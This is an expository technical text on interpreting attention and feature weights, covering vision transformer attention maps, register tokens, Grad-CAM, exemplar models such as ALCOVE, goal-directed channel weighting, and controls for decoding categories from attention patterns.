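Using gradients makes an attention map specific to a class. The gradient of the wren score with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the score would change if that weight increased slightly. With a single attention step and weights treated as independent, the gradients in the example are exactly 0.1 and 2.0. Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives 0.08 and 0.40, the true contributions to the wren score.

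A real network has many steps between an attention weight and the score, so the gradient describes only the effect of a very small change in that weight. If the score is already so high that a little more weight on the bill makes no difference, the gradient can be near zero even though removing the bill would change the answer.

Chefer and colleagues combined gradients with *relevance*, a quantity that starts as 1 at the chosen class and is shared out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each part contributed. Their normalisation keeps the total constant on the way down. If $G_l$ is the table of gradients for a layer's attention weights, $\rho_l$ is the table of relevance scores and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, each layer gets the matrix

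$$\bar{A}_l = I + \text{mean over heads of } (G_l \odot \rho_l)^+$$

and the matrices are multiplied together as in rollout. The plus sign means that negative entries become zero. The result differs between classes, so in a photograph with two animals it can highlight a different one for each label.

Setting the negative entries to zero also removes information. In the earlier robin example, the bill had weight 0.7 and a value of −1 for the wren score, which made it the main evidence against "wren". A map showing only positive contributions to "wren" would leave the bill dark. Explaining why the network rejected a label requires the negative contributions as well.

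### How training changes the maps

Networks with the same architecture can have very different maps if they learned in different ways. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, compared six Base-size vision transformers, two for each of three kinds of training:

- **Explicit supervision.** One model learned from class labels. The other, CLIP, learned to match images with their captions.
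- **Contrastive training.** DINO and MoCo learned, without labels, to give similar outputs for different views of the same image.
- **Reconstruction.** MAE and BEiT learned to fill in missing parts of images.

Walmer and colleagues averaged each head's attention map for the class token over 5,000 images from 50 classes. In the middle and later layers of DINO and MoCo, most averages were blobs in the centre. These heads tend to follow the main object, which photographers usually put in the middle. MAE and BEiT had more varied maps that covered more of the image, probably because they must reconstruct every region, which requires information from the whole image.

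The two explicitly supervised models had what Walmer and colleagues call "Sparse Repeating Patterns", scattered bright positions "with seemingly no spatial meaning". The same patterns recurred across heads and layers, for the patches as well as for the class token. They remained after averaging over thousands of images, so much of the attention weight must go to the same positions whatever the image shows. Weight that stays the same for every image can't indicate that a photograph shows a wren, although smaller variations around it might.

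Yet the vectors in these layers kept improving. The label-trained model had the best classification accuracy of the six, 83.8% on ImageNet, when Walmer and colleagues labelled each image by its nearest neighbours using the class token from the very last layer. Its maps from the early and middle layers had overlapped much better with the objects. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the analysis of the scene is complete by the later layers, which use their capacity to compute the answer. They didn't test that explanation, but the result still shows that the layer where the category is most available need not give the most readable map.

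DINO's attention maps are popular with researchers because they often trace objects, which makes them easy to interpret. But a classifier trained on labels may identify birds just as well with maps that make no sense to a human viewer.

### Bright patches in empty background

Many large vision transformers give very high attention to a few patches of plain sky or wall. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots in DINOv2, a successor of DINO, to patches whose output vectors are about ten times as long as the rest. Such patches made up 2.37% of the total in the largest model, which has 40 layers. They stood out from around layer 15, appeared only after a third of training, and mostly lay where a patch looked like its neighbours and so added little information.

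Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on individual patch vectors to find out what information these patches contained. The models recovered the position of an ordinary patch 41.7% of the time, but that of a high-norm patch only 22.8% of the time. They also reconstructed the pixels of high-norm patches less accurately.

High-norm patch vectors were, however, better than ordinary ones for predicting the class of the whole image. On a benchmark of bird species, a classifier given a single ordinary patch vector was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 84.9% for a single high-norm patch vector and 91.3% for the class token. The gap between ordinary and high-norm vectors was much smaller on ImageNet (65.8% against 69.0%), though Baxevanakis and colleagues found a wider one when they repeated the experiment (50.0% against 68.3%).

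Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches it doesn't need to store information about the whole image. So if the class token attends strongly to a patch of sky behind a wren, it may be collecting a summary that includes the wren's bill and plumage, though someone reading the map would conclude that the network relied on the background.

Researchers can even choose the position of such a patch. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues found that fewer than ten neurons in one feed-forward network of a CLIP-type model consistently caused the long vectors. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero at all other patches. The long vector then appeared at the chosen patch, and the class token's attention followed. They could use this method to arrange the bright spots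 in the shape of a heart.

They also moved the long vectors out of the image and into an extra token that started as all zeros. The attention maps became clean, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. When they silenced the neurons without providing another place for the long vectors, accuracy dropped by about 20%. The network therefore needed the long vectors, but they didn't have to be at any particular place in the picture. This means we can't necessarily infer from a patch's location what information the class token gets from it.

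The extra token imitates an earlier remedy from Darcet and colleagues, who trained networks with several additional tokens, called *registers*, which the network can use for storage and discards at the end. The long patch vectors disappeared, and DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. Jiang and colleagues' method has the advantage of working on an already trained network without retraining. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four registers as standard. Its maps are clearer than those of an older supervised model, which the paper attributes to the registers together with a new way of encoding position.

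A clean map can mislead because it shows only attention to the image patches. Attention that would fall on the sky in a model without registers may instead fall on a register, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. Researchers using a model with registers should report how much of the class token's attention goes to them. If the registers receive most of it, even a map that is brightest on the bird's bill describes only a small part of what the class token collects.

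It is not fully clear what the registers contain. Jiang and colleagues could read the ImageNet class from one trained register with 83.1% accuracy. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a network to rebuild images from the four registers alone and recovered some colour and texture but little of the objects or their layout. When they rebuilt an image from one image's patches and another's registers, the brightness shifted towards the second image in 19 of 20 cases. The two findings are compatible, since a vector can contain enough information to tell a wren from a robin but not enough to draw either. But they show that conclusions about what a register stores depend heavily on the decoder.

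Registers don't solve every problem with the background either. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) compared each patch's final vector with the class token's and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside a box around the object. The patch was inside the box in 42.7% of images for an ordinary vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for a convolutional network.

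They then covered the most similar patches in the input photograph. Accuracy didn't fall, even with more than half of the image hidden, but it fell sharply when they covered the least similar patches. This fits the idea that background patches hold copies of information from the object, which the network can store elsewhere if those patches are gone. Shi and colleagues call this "lazy aggregation" and propose building the class token only from patches whose features change little under a smoothing filter.

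Their measure is similarity between vectors, not attention, and DINO scores only 45.3% on it although its attention maps often follow the object. In one DINOv2 model, Baxevanakis and colleagues found a patch that dominated the attention map without having an unusually long vector. They also found long vectors in several small models. In PVT, position could be recovered perfectly from these vectors, the opposite of what happens in DINOv2. One therefore has to check what a bright background patch contains in a given model before interpreting it.

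### Filtering the maps

Recent methods try to remove noise from maps after the network has produced them. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) introduces RFEM, which computes a separate rollout for each head and keeps only the entries that exceed the head's mean by a set number of standard deviations. It then adds up these entries across heads, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. A second version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for the chosen class.

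They compared these with other methods on photographs of Mexican buildings. One of them, SAW, also scales attention by gradients before applying rollout. The insertion and deletion scores measure how the model's confidence changes as parts of the image are added or removed in the order given by the map. The last column compares the map with where people looked.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Correlation with human gaze |
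|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.848 | 0.345 | 0.410 |
| RFEM | 0.867 | 0.323 | 0.450 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.867 | 0.325 | 0.447 |
| SAW | 0.861 | 0.296 | 0.458 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.878 | 0.282 | 0.489 |

Filtering and adding gradients each improved on plain rollout in all three columns. The gains are small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.09 for insertion and 0.17 for gaze. Adding gradients also made the maps less stable, raising the score from 1.76 for RFEM to 3.59 for RFEM-Class on a measure where lower is better. Agreement with human gaze makes a map more plausible to people, but it isn't evidence of what the network based its classification on, because the network may use something that people don't look at.

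The separate rollouts are also hard to interpret. RFEM multiplies the weights of head 3 in one layer by those of head 3 in the next, but each layer mixes the output of all its heads before passing it on, so heads with the same number have no special connection.

The filter depends on the assumption that rare, strong attention marks important regions and not background. That assumption can fail badly in a network with high-norm patches, because a patch of sky that holds a summary of the image gets the rare, strong attention that the filter keeps. The attention weights alone can't distinguish this patch from a bird's bill that the class token attends to for its shape, so one has to examine the vectors at both places.

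## Reading learned weights on features

Unlike attention between patches, a feature weighting makes clear which feature each weight belongs to. If a model gives bill curvature a weight of 0.9 and size a weight of 0.1, curvature counts for more. But the weights don't show which category they are being used to recognise. The reason is easiest to see in psychologists' models of category learning, which may have only two or three weights.

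### One weighting for several categories

Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model assumes that people remember individual examples of a category and classify a new item by its similarity to those examples. Each item is a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as size. Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, gives the distance between items $i$ and $j$ as

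$$d_{ij} = \Big(\sum_m w_m\,|x_{im}-x_{jm}|^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

where $x_{im}$ is the value of item $i$ on dimension $m$ and $w_m$ is the attention weight on that dimension. The weights add up to 1. With $r = 1$ the differences simply add up, and with $r = 2$ the distance is a straight line. A higher weight stretches the space along its dimension, so that differences on it count for more. Similarity falls with distance:

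$$s_{ij} = \exp(-c\,d_{ij}^{\,p})$$

Here $c$ is the person's overall sensitivity to differences, and $p$ sets the shape of the decline in similarity. The probability of answering "category 1" is the summed similarity to the stored examples of category 1, divided by the summed similarity to all stored examples. A response-bias parameter allows for people who favour one answer.

Suppose someone remembers one example each of four kinds of bird, with invented values on scales from 0 to 10:

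| Stored example | Bill curvature | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Wren | 4 | 1 |
| Sparrow | 1 | 3 |
| Curlew | 8 | 9 |
| Plover | 1 | 5 |

The weights are 0.9 on curvature and 0.1 on size, with $r$, $c$ and $p$ all 1 and no bias. A new small bird has a curvature of 4 and a size of 3, so it has the wren's bill and the sparrow's size. Its distance is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from the wren and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 from the sparrow. In a choice between the two, the model outputs "wren" with probability 0.92. A new wading bird has a curvature of 7 and a size of 5. Its distance is 1.3 from the curlew and 5.4 from the plover, and in a choice between those two, the model outputs "curlew" with probability 0.98.

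The weights strongly affect both answers. With 0.1 on curvature and 0.9 on size, the probabilities drop to 0.18 and 0.04, so the model would call the first bird a sparrow and the second a plover. Yet the weights are the same for both divisions and for both sides of each, so someone who knew only the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 couldn't tell which birds the model was sorting. If the labels on the stored wren and sparrow were swapped, the same weights would produce the opposite answers. The weights are sufficient for each division only together with the stored examples and their labels.

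Something close to this happened in Nosofsky's own experiment. He showed students semicircles in four sizes, each with a line inside at one of four angles. Four groups each learned a different way to sort these sixteen figures into two categories. One group sorted by size and another by angle. For a "criss-cross" group, small figures with steep lines belonged with large figures with shallow lines. A "diagonal" group could sort by angle, apart from one exception in each category. A fifth group identified the figures one by one, and Nosofsky used their mistakes to estimate how similar the figures looked. He then fitted the weights to each sorting group's answers.

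| Group | Fitted weight on angle | Variance explained | Variance explained with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.10 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Angle | 0.98 | 99.6% | 86.4% |
| Criss-cross | 0.80 | 95.2% | 83.1% |
| Diagonal | 0.81 | 98.4% | 85.0% |

The last two groups learned different categories from the same figures but had nearly identical weights. The match is somewhat fragile, since without a response bias in the model, the criss-cross weight rises to 0.93 while the diagonal weight stays at 0.81. The fitted sensitivities also differed (1.62 and 2.42). But it would be hard to tell from a weight of about 0.8 on angle which categories a group had learned.

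The weights don't show how a person stores a category either. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* uses the same kind of weights in a model that stores every example and in one that stores only an average, or prototype, for each category. *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect* uses them in a model that also counts how different an item is from the examples of other categories.

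### How ALCOVE learns its weights

Nosofsky estimated the weights from people's answers, and his model doesn't explain how people arrive at them. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, turned the model into a small neural network that learns them. It has one unit for each stored example, which is active to the extent that the new item resembles that example. In the simplest version, the activity of unit $j$ is

$$s_j = \exp\Big(-c\sum_i w_i\,|h_{ji}-x_i|\Big)$$

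where $h_{ji}$ is the stored example's value on dimension $i$ and $x_i$ is the new item's. Each example is connected to each category $k$ by an *association weight* $u_{kj}$, which can be negative, and the output for the category is $o_k = \sum_j u_{kj}s_j$.

After each answer the network receives the correct outputs $t_k$ and changes both kinds of weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. As Galdo and colleagues (2022) note, reducing error is the only goal of learning in this model. Working out the slope for an attention weight gives

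$$\Delta w_i = -\lambda c \sum_j \Big[\sum_k (t_k-o_k)\,u_{kj}\Big]\, s_j\,|h_{ji}-x_i|$$

where $\lambda$ is a learning rate. Suppose the network sees a wren and answers "sparrow" too strongly. The stored sparrows contributed to the error, so the term in square brackets is negative for them, and every dimension on which the wren differs from them gains weight. The stored wrens supported the right answer, so dimensions on which the new wren differs from them lose weight. Over many trials, weight moves to curvature if curvature varies between the categories and little within them.

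If all the association weights are zero, the sum is zero and attention doesn't change. ALCOVE therefore has to connect some examples with categories before it can learn what to attend to. Kruschke showed this with a set of figures that mostly followed a simple rule but included two exceptions, which appeared four times as often as the other figures. The network learned the exceptions better at first. Later, when associations had formed and attention had moved away from the irrelevant dimension, it did better on the figures that followed the rule. On this account, some category learning would come before the shift of attention, which bears on the dispute over attentional weighting in human perception.

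ALCOVE also separates attention weights, which all categories share, from association weights, the only ones that connect anything with "wren" in particular. The two are easy to confuse in larger networks. In *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992) found that explaining how people learn required both stored examples and learning from error. Of the models they compared, only the network that combined the two accounted for all the main patterns in two experiments. Unequal attention weights didn't seem critical for explaining the course of learning in those experiments.

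Attention weights can outlast the categories for which a person learned them. *Models of Attentional Learning* (Kruschke, 2009) describes an experiment with items that varied in three features, two of which jointly determined the category. Once people had learned the categories, the rule changed so that a single feature determined the category. For some people it was one of the two features that had mattered before, and for others it was the one they had learned to ignore. Four items changed category in both cases, but people learned the first change much more easily, probably because they carried their old attention weights over to the new categories.

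Some evidence suggests that such weights correspond to something in the brain. Braunlich and Love (2018), in *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge*, fitted attention weights to the answers of 20 people who had learned to sort coloured shapes, and tried to decode each feature from scans of their visual cortex. The more weight a person gave to colour, the more accurately a decoder could tell red from green. The effect was small, about 8 percentage points between no weight and full weight, but a second set of scans gave nearly the same figure. Luthra, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Category learning drives cortical attentional gain to diagnostic dimensions of perceptual information*, report a related effect for sounds. In Braunlich and Love's study, a high weight went with a clearer representation of a feature's value, such as "red", which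 does not determine the category that red things belonged to.

### Class weights in image networks

In many convolutional networks, the last step before the class scores averages each feature channel over the whole picture. Bolei Zhou and colleagues used this design in 2016 for *class activation mapping*. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the response of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions and $u_{ck}$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$, the score (leaving out a constant) is

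$$s_c = \sum_k u_{ck}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j)=\sum_k u_{ck}A^k_{ij}$$

The class activation map $M_c$ averages to exactly the score, so it shows how much each position contributed to the last step, which attention rollout is not guaranteed to show.

In a simple example, a network has two channels and three positions. The first channel responds to thin, curved shapes, with an activation of 3 at the bill and 1 at a bent twig. The second responds to brown feathers, with an activation of 2 at the wing. The weights on the two channels are 2 and 1 for "wren", and −1 and 1 for "sparrow".

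| | Bill | Wing | Twig | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren map | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Sparrow map | −3 | 2 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Difference | 9 | 0 | 3 | 4.0 |

The wing and the twig are equally bright in the wren map, but the wing adds the same amount to the wren and sparrow scores, so it doesn't help the network choose between the two birds. The twig does affect the choice, because the network averages over positions and counts a thin, curved twig in the same way as a bill. The difference between the wren and sparrow maps therefore better explains why the network classified the bird as a wren rather than a sparrow, though it doesn't show what earlier layers mixed into each position.

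*Grad-CAM*, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the method to networks without this last averaging step. It replaces the class weights with gradients, averaged over positions:

$$\gamma_{ck} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{Map}_c(i,j) = \Big(\sum_k \gamma_{ck}A^k_{ij}\Big)^+$$

In a network that ends with averaging, the gradient is $u_{ck}/Z$ everywhere, so the result is the class activation map, rescaled and with negative values removed. In other networks the weights change from photograph to photograph. Averaging the gradient can also hide a channel that matters. If more response at the bill would raise the score and more response at the twig would lower it by the same amount, the channel's weight is zero and the channel disappears from the map.

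The class weights $u_{ck}$ are closer to ALCOVE's association weights than to its attention weights. They connect features with one category, and two classes with the same weights (and constants) would always get the same score. In that respect, we can learn more about wrens from them than from an attention weight of 0.9 on curvature. Like the field-guide entry mentioned earlier, they may record what wrens are like, but only in combination with the channels. If the first channel responded to wheels, the weights 2 and 1 would describe something else.

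Grad-CAM's weights vary with both the photograph and the class, but whoever makes the map chooses the class beforehand. Grad-CAM will produce a "wren" map for a photograph of a teapot, and that map may well differ from the "sparrow" map of the same photograph. The maps differ because they are computed from different class scores, so the difference doesn't show that the network has found either bird. Comparisons with randomized networks can check whether such maps depend on what the network learned, which is a separate question.

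### Gates computed from the picture

Squeeze-and-excitation, which Hu, Shen and Sun described in 2018, lets a convolutional network weight its own channels afresh for each image. The network averages every channel over the picture, passes the list of averages $z$ through two small layers, and gets a *gate* between 0 and 1 for each channel:

$$g = \sigma\big(V_2\,(V_1 z)^+\big), \qquad \tilde A^k = g_k A^k$$

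$V_1$ and $V_2$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the network which class to look for, so any difference between its gates for wrens and sparrows would have to come from the photographs.

Hu and colleagues compared the average gates for photographs of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. The gates were almost the same for all four classes in the early layers, but differed much more deeper in the network. The difference largely disappeared again close to the output. Most gates in one of the last blocks were near 1, which leaves the channels almost unchanged, and the four classes had similar patterns in the final block. Hu and colleagues concluded that the last gates matter less than the earlier ones, and they could remove the last gates with little loss of accuracy.

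The deeper gates therefore carry some information about the class, though perhaps not much. Goldfish and cliffs differ in colour, texture and nearly everything else, so a gate that responds only to orange would separate them. The network also computes the gates from the channel averages alone, so they can't contain any information about the class that those averages lack. They can make the evidence for "goldfish" already in the channels easier to use, for instance by weakening channels that respond to water plants. If the gates were the network's representation of the category, it would be odd for them to become less specific just before the network gives its answer.

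### Weights trained for one target

When a person looks for their keys, their visual system can adjust before the keys come into view. Luo, Roads and Love (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built this kind of attention into VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise 1,000 classes. They inserted 512 weights after its fourth block of layers, one for each channel. Each weight started at 1 and could fall to 0 or rise without limit. They trained a separate set of weights for each of 200 target classes and kept the rest of the network fixed.

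A number $\alpha$ determined how much the target counted during training. Training multiplied the error on a photograph of the target by $\alpha$ and the error on any other photograph by $(1-\alpha)/999$. At $\alpha = 0.001$ all classes counted equally, at 0.5 the target counted as much as the other 999 together, and at 1 only the target counted. Using five values of $\alpha$ for each target produced 1,000 sets of weights.

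Luo and colleagues then tested each set on equal numbers of photographs with and without its target. A "hit" meant that the target was among the network's top five answers when it was in the picture, and a "false alarm" that it was among them when it wasn't. Both became more frequent as $\alpha$ increased. More hits alone would prove little, because a network that always answers "wren" never misses one. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity:

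$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. In an invented example, a 70% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate give a $d'$ of 1.81. If attention raises these rates to 90% and 20%, $d'$ rises to 2.12, but if it raises them to 97% and 50%, $d'$ is only 1.88.

In the actual results, $d'$ was highest at $\alpha = 0.5$ for ordinary photographs and for pairs of photographs blended into one. It was highest at $\alpha = 0.999$ for "natural adversarial" photographs, which are unedited pictures that tend to mislead such networks. The network's bias towards the target grew steadily with $\alpha$ in all three tests. The best weights therefore made the network both more inclined to name the target and better at telling it from other things.

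Luo and colleagues also retrained the network's last layer for each target, adjusting 4,096,000 weights. The 512 attention weights did better overall. The researchers suggest this is because changes to the last layer come too late to affect how the network processes the picture. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the larger number of weights made overfitting easier.

One demonstration used a well-known photograph of a dalmatian that is barely visible against a speckled background. The network's top classification was "shower curtain", at 5%, but with the dalmatian weights in place it became "dalmatian", at 55%. This resembles how people make out the dog once someone tells them it is there. The false alarms are a reason for caution, though, because the same weights might also produce "dalmatian" for speckled pictures with no dalmatian in them.

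In one sense these weights are closer to a representation of the category than any others discussed so far, because each target has its own set. If the sets differ enough, someone who saw only the 512 numbers could look up which target they were for. But this would only identify the target of the search, since the weights for "dalmatian" are the same whether the picture shows a dalmatian or a cat. The weights would not be mistaken if there were no dalmatian, just as a shopping list is not mistaken when the shop has run out of milk, so they represent at most a goal.

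Even the goal comes from outside the network. During training, the photographs' labels determined which errors counted most. During the tests, the experimenters chose which set of weights to insert. VGG-16 has no state that means "look for dalmatians" and selects the weights. Luo and colleagues attribute that role in people to the prefrontal cortex, and they suggest adding a second network to compute the weights from the current goal. The input to that second network would already specify the category, and the weights would implement the instruction.

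### Preference and effect

Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, had used the same network to ask which channels attention should strengthen. They didn't train any attention weights. Instead they measured each channel's preference for a category, $f_c$, as its average response to pictures of that category minus its average response to all pictures, divided by the standard deviation. With attention to category $c$, a unit that would have received the input $I$ has the activity

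$$x = \big[(1+\beta f_c)\,I\big]^+$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of attention. Channels that prefer the category become more active, and channels that respond to it less than average become less active.

For each of 20 categories, Lindsay and Miller trained a classifier on ordinary photographs to detect whether the category was present. They then tested it on two harder kinds of image, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Without attention, accuracy was 64.4% on two overlaid photographs and 55.6% on a grid of four. Attention at the last convolutional layer raised these figures by 18.8 and 22.8 percentage points, respectively. These gains are best-case figures because Lindsay and Miller used the most effective strength for each category and layer. Here too, stronger attention increased both hits and false alarms, and beyond a certain strength it lowered accuracy. Moderate attention still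 worked better than making the classifier more likely to answer "yes", and reversing the preferences made performance worse.

Lindsay and Miller also weighted the channels by gradients, which measure how a change in a channel's activity would affect the network's answer. The two methods reached the same peak at the last layers, but gradients did better in the middle of the network (layers 5 to 8 for overlaid photographs and 5 to 9 for grids). The correlation between a channel's preferences and its gradients rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to about 0.5 in the last. Some channels in the last four layers responded strongly to a category but had negative gradients for it, so increasing their activity would have made the network less likely to give that answer.

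Information and use are separate criteria for representation. A channel that prefers wrens carries information about them, but its gradient measures how much the model uses that channel in the classification. The channels that respond most to wrens may therefore not be the ones the classification depends on, even a few layers before the output.

As in the study by Luo and colleagues, the category comes from outside the network. Lindsay and Miller calculated the channels' preferences from labelled pictures, then selected those for the category they wanted the network to find. The preferences for wrens describe how the channels respond to wrens, and they affect the network only when an experimenter applies them.

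One target of attention can also require different weightings, as two further tasks show. Both used pictures with two striped patches that differed in colour and in the angle of their stripes. In one task, the network had to detect whether stripes at a given angle were present. In the other, it had to identify the colour of the patch with stripes at that angle. The tasks shared the same target and the same channel preferences, which depend only on how the channels respond to that angle. But the gradients for the two tasks were unrelated or slightly opposed, because channels that help to detect an angle needn't help to identify a colour. Lindsay and Miller propose recording from the same brain cells during both tasks to learn which kind of weighting the brain uses.

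## Testing whether the category can be decoded from the attention pattern

If a vision transformer attends to wrens and robins differently, a decoder trained only on its attention weights should be able to identify which bird is in a photograph. This is easy to test, but a decoder can also succeed for uninteresting reasons.

### Training the decoder

The researcher runs the network on labelled photographs and records its attention weights. *Prior Knowledge-Guided Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2022) uses the class token's weight on every patch, but not on itself, separately for each head in the last layer. For the Base model this gives 12 × 196 = 2,352 numbers per photograph, or 28,224 with all 12 layers. The researcher has to exclude the value vectors, because the decoder might use them to identify the bird from its plumage.

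Each head's weights add up to 1, so the class token's weight on itself can still be recovered from the patch weights. To test only where in the picture the attention goes, the researcher can rescale each head's patch weights so that they alone add up to 1.

The usual decoder is logistic regression. It gives each class $c$ a score

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j \beta_{cj}\,a_j$$

where $a_j$ are the recorded weights and $b_c$ and $\beta_{cj}$ are learned numbers, and it picks the class with the highest score. A more powerful decoder could do a lot of recognition of its own, so its success would tell us less about the network. But logistic regression ties each coefficient to a fixed place in the picture. If the wren sits three patches further left, the same pattern meets different coefficients, and the decoder may miss it. A small convolutional decoder copes better with such shifts, so it makes sense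 to try both.

With 200 species and all 28,224 weights, logistic regression has more than 5.6 million coefficients, enough to memorise the training photographs. Only its accuracy on new photographs is therefore evidence that the category can be decoded. The new photographs should show different birds, because two shots of the same wren on the same branch produce nearly the same map.

### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

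The first control measures how accurate a decoder is when the labels are random. The researcher shuffles the labels among the photographs, retrains the decoder and tests it again. If 60% of the photographs show wrens, a decoder that always answers "wren" is right 60% of the time, and this control will show that. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much the accuracy varies by chance. Shuffling by individual bird instead of by photograph also helps detect whether the same birds appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, the decoder can learn each bird's false label and will still beat chance.

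The second control repeats the procedure on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Its attention still depends on the picture, because it computes the keys from the pixels. White swans on dark water will get different patterns from brown wrens on brown twigs, and a decoder may be able to separate them. Only accuracy above this baseline can be due to what the trained network learned. Attention in an untrained network is often nearly uniform, so the researcher should standardise the attention weights of both networks. Otherwise the decoder may miss small but regular differences in the untrained one.

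### The outline

The third control matters most, because a decoder could name the species from a head's attention map even if the head applies the same rule to every species. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every patch that contains part of a bird and none to the rest. Its map is a silhouette of the bird, and a wren's short body and cocked tail are easy to recognise in silhouette.

The network itself may get nothing from that shape. If the bird covers $n$ patches, the class token receives

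$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{bird}} v_j$$

which is the average of their value vectors. Unless the value vectors encode position, this average would be the same if the patches were in any other arrangement. The silhouette is in the weights, but the attention step doesn't pass it on.

To control for this, the researcher trains another decoder on a plain outline of the bird, drawn by hand or by a separate program. The outline should have the same resolution as the attention map, for instance by recording how much of each patch the bird covers. If $C$ is the category, $A$ the attention pattern and $O$ the outline, then

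$$I(C;\,A,O) = I(C;\,O) + I(C;\,A \mid O)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The last term is the information the attention pattern adds beyond the outline. In practice, the researcher compares a decoder given only the outline with one given both the outline and the attention weights. If the first is right 55% of the time and the second 56%, the attention pattern adds very little.

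Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that a classifier can often predict an image's class from a map of its important pixels. They used attribution methods, which score each pixel's importance to a classifier's answer, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They turned the scores into black-and-white masks marking the most important pixels and trained a new classifier on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images. Object outlines probably explain part of this, and *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) also treats the shape of an object mask as a useful signal for predicting the class. But attribution scores depend on the original classifier's answer, so the masks may reveal that answer in other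 ways too. Attention maps are also different from attribution maps, and a classifier trained on them might be more or less accurate.

A network does not necessarily use an object's outline, even when the outline is enough to identify the category. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed people and four convolutional networks black silhouettes of objects from 16 categories. The networks recognised far fewer silhouettes than the people did, although both had recognised almost all the original photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that silhouettes look very different from the networks' training images, which could explain some of the gap.

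Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they cut photographs into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline, a standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up smaller shapes, it kept only 28%. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not on texture as Geirhos and colleagues had argued. On either account, a ResNet-50 mostly doesn't need the overall outline. The 83% may be slightly too high, because Burgert and colleagues chose mainly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Vision transformers may also depend more on outlines than convolutional networks do.

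### Heads that trace objects

The outline problem is especially relevant to DINO. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced this model and found heads in its last layer whose maps follow separate objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. The finding concerns the attention weights themselves, since *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) explains that one can compute such an object mask without value vectors.

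To measure the effect, Caron and colleagues kept the most heavily weighted patches that together held 60% of a map's weight. They compared the region these patches covered with the object's true region by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. The table gives the results for a small vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. The last column shows how well ImageNet photographs can be classified by comparing the network's final vectors with those of labelled photographs.

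| Training | Overlap of map and object | Accuracy from final vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0% | not reported |
| With labels | 27.3% | 79.8% |
| DINO | 45.9% | 74.5% |

An overlap of 22% requires no learning, since a network with random weights reaches it. With 8-pixel patches, the label-trained network scored 23.7%, barely above the 21.8% for random weights. DINO's maps follow objects much better than the label-trained network's, but its vectors are somewhat worse for classification.

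Caron and colleagues write that the maps show DINO "automatically learns class-specific features". The overlap measure can't support this claim, since a head that traced every object perfectly would get a perfect score without distinguishing any two classes. A decoder would probably do quite well on DINO's maps, but only the outline control could show whether the maps contain more than silhouettes.

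Later work has described these heads more systematically. Walmer and colleagues measured the overlap in every layer, using the best head in each, and found that it levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all six of their networks. MoCo, MAE and BEiT could match DINO. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) calls the earlier analysis of DINO "often qualitative" and examines all heads in every layer, instead of only those in the last.

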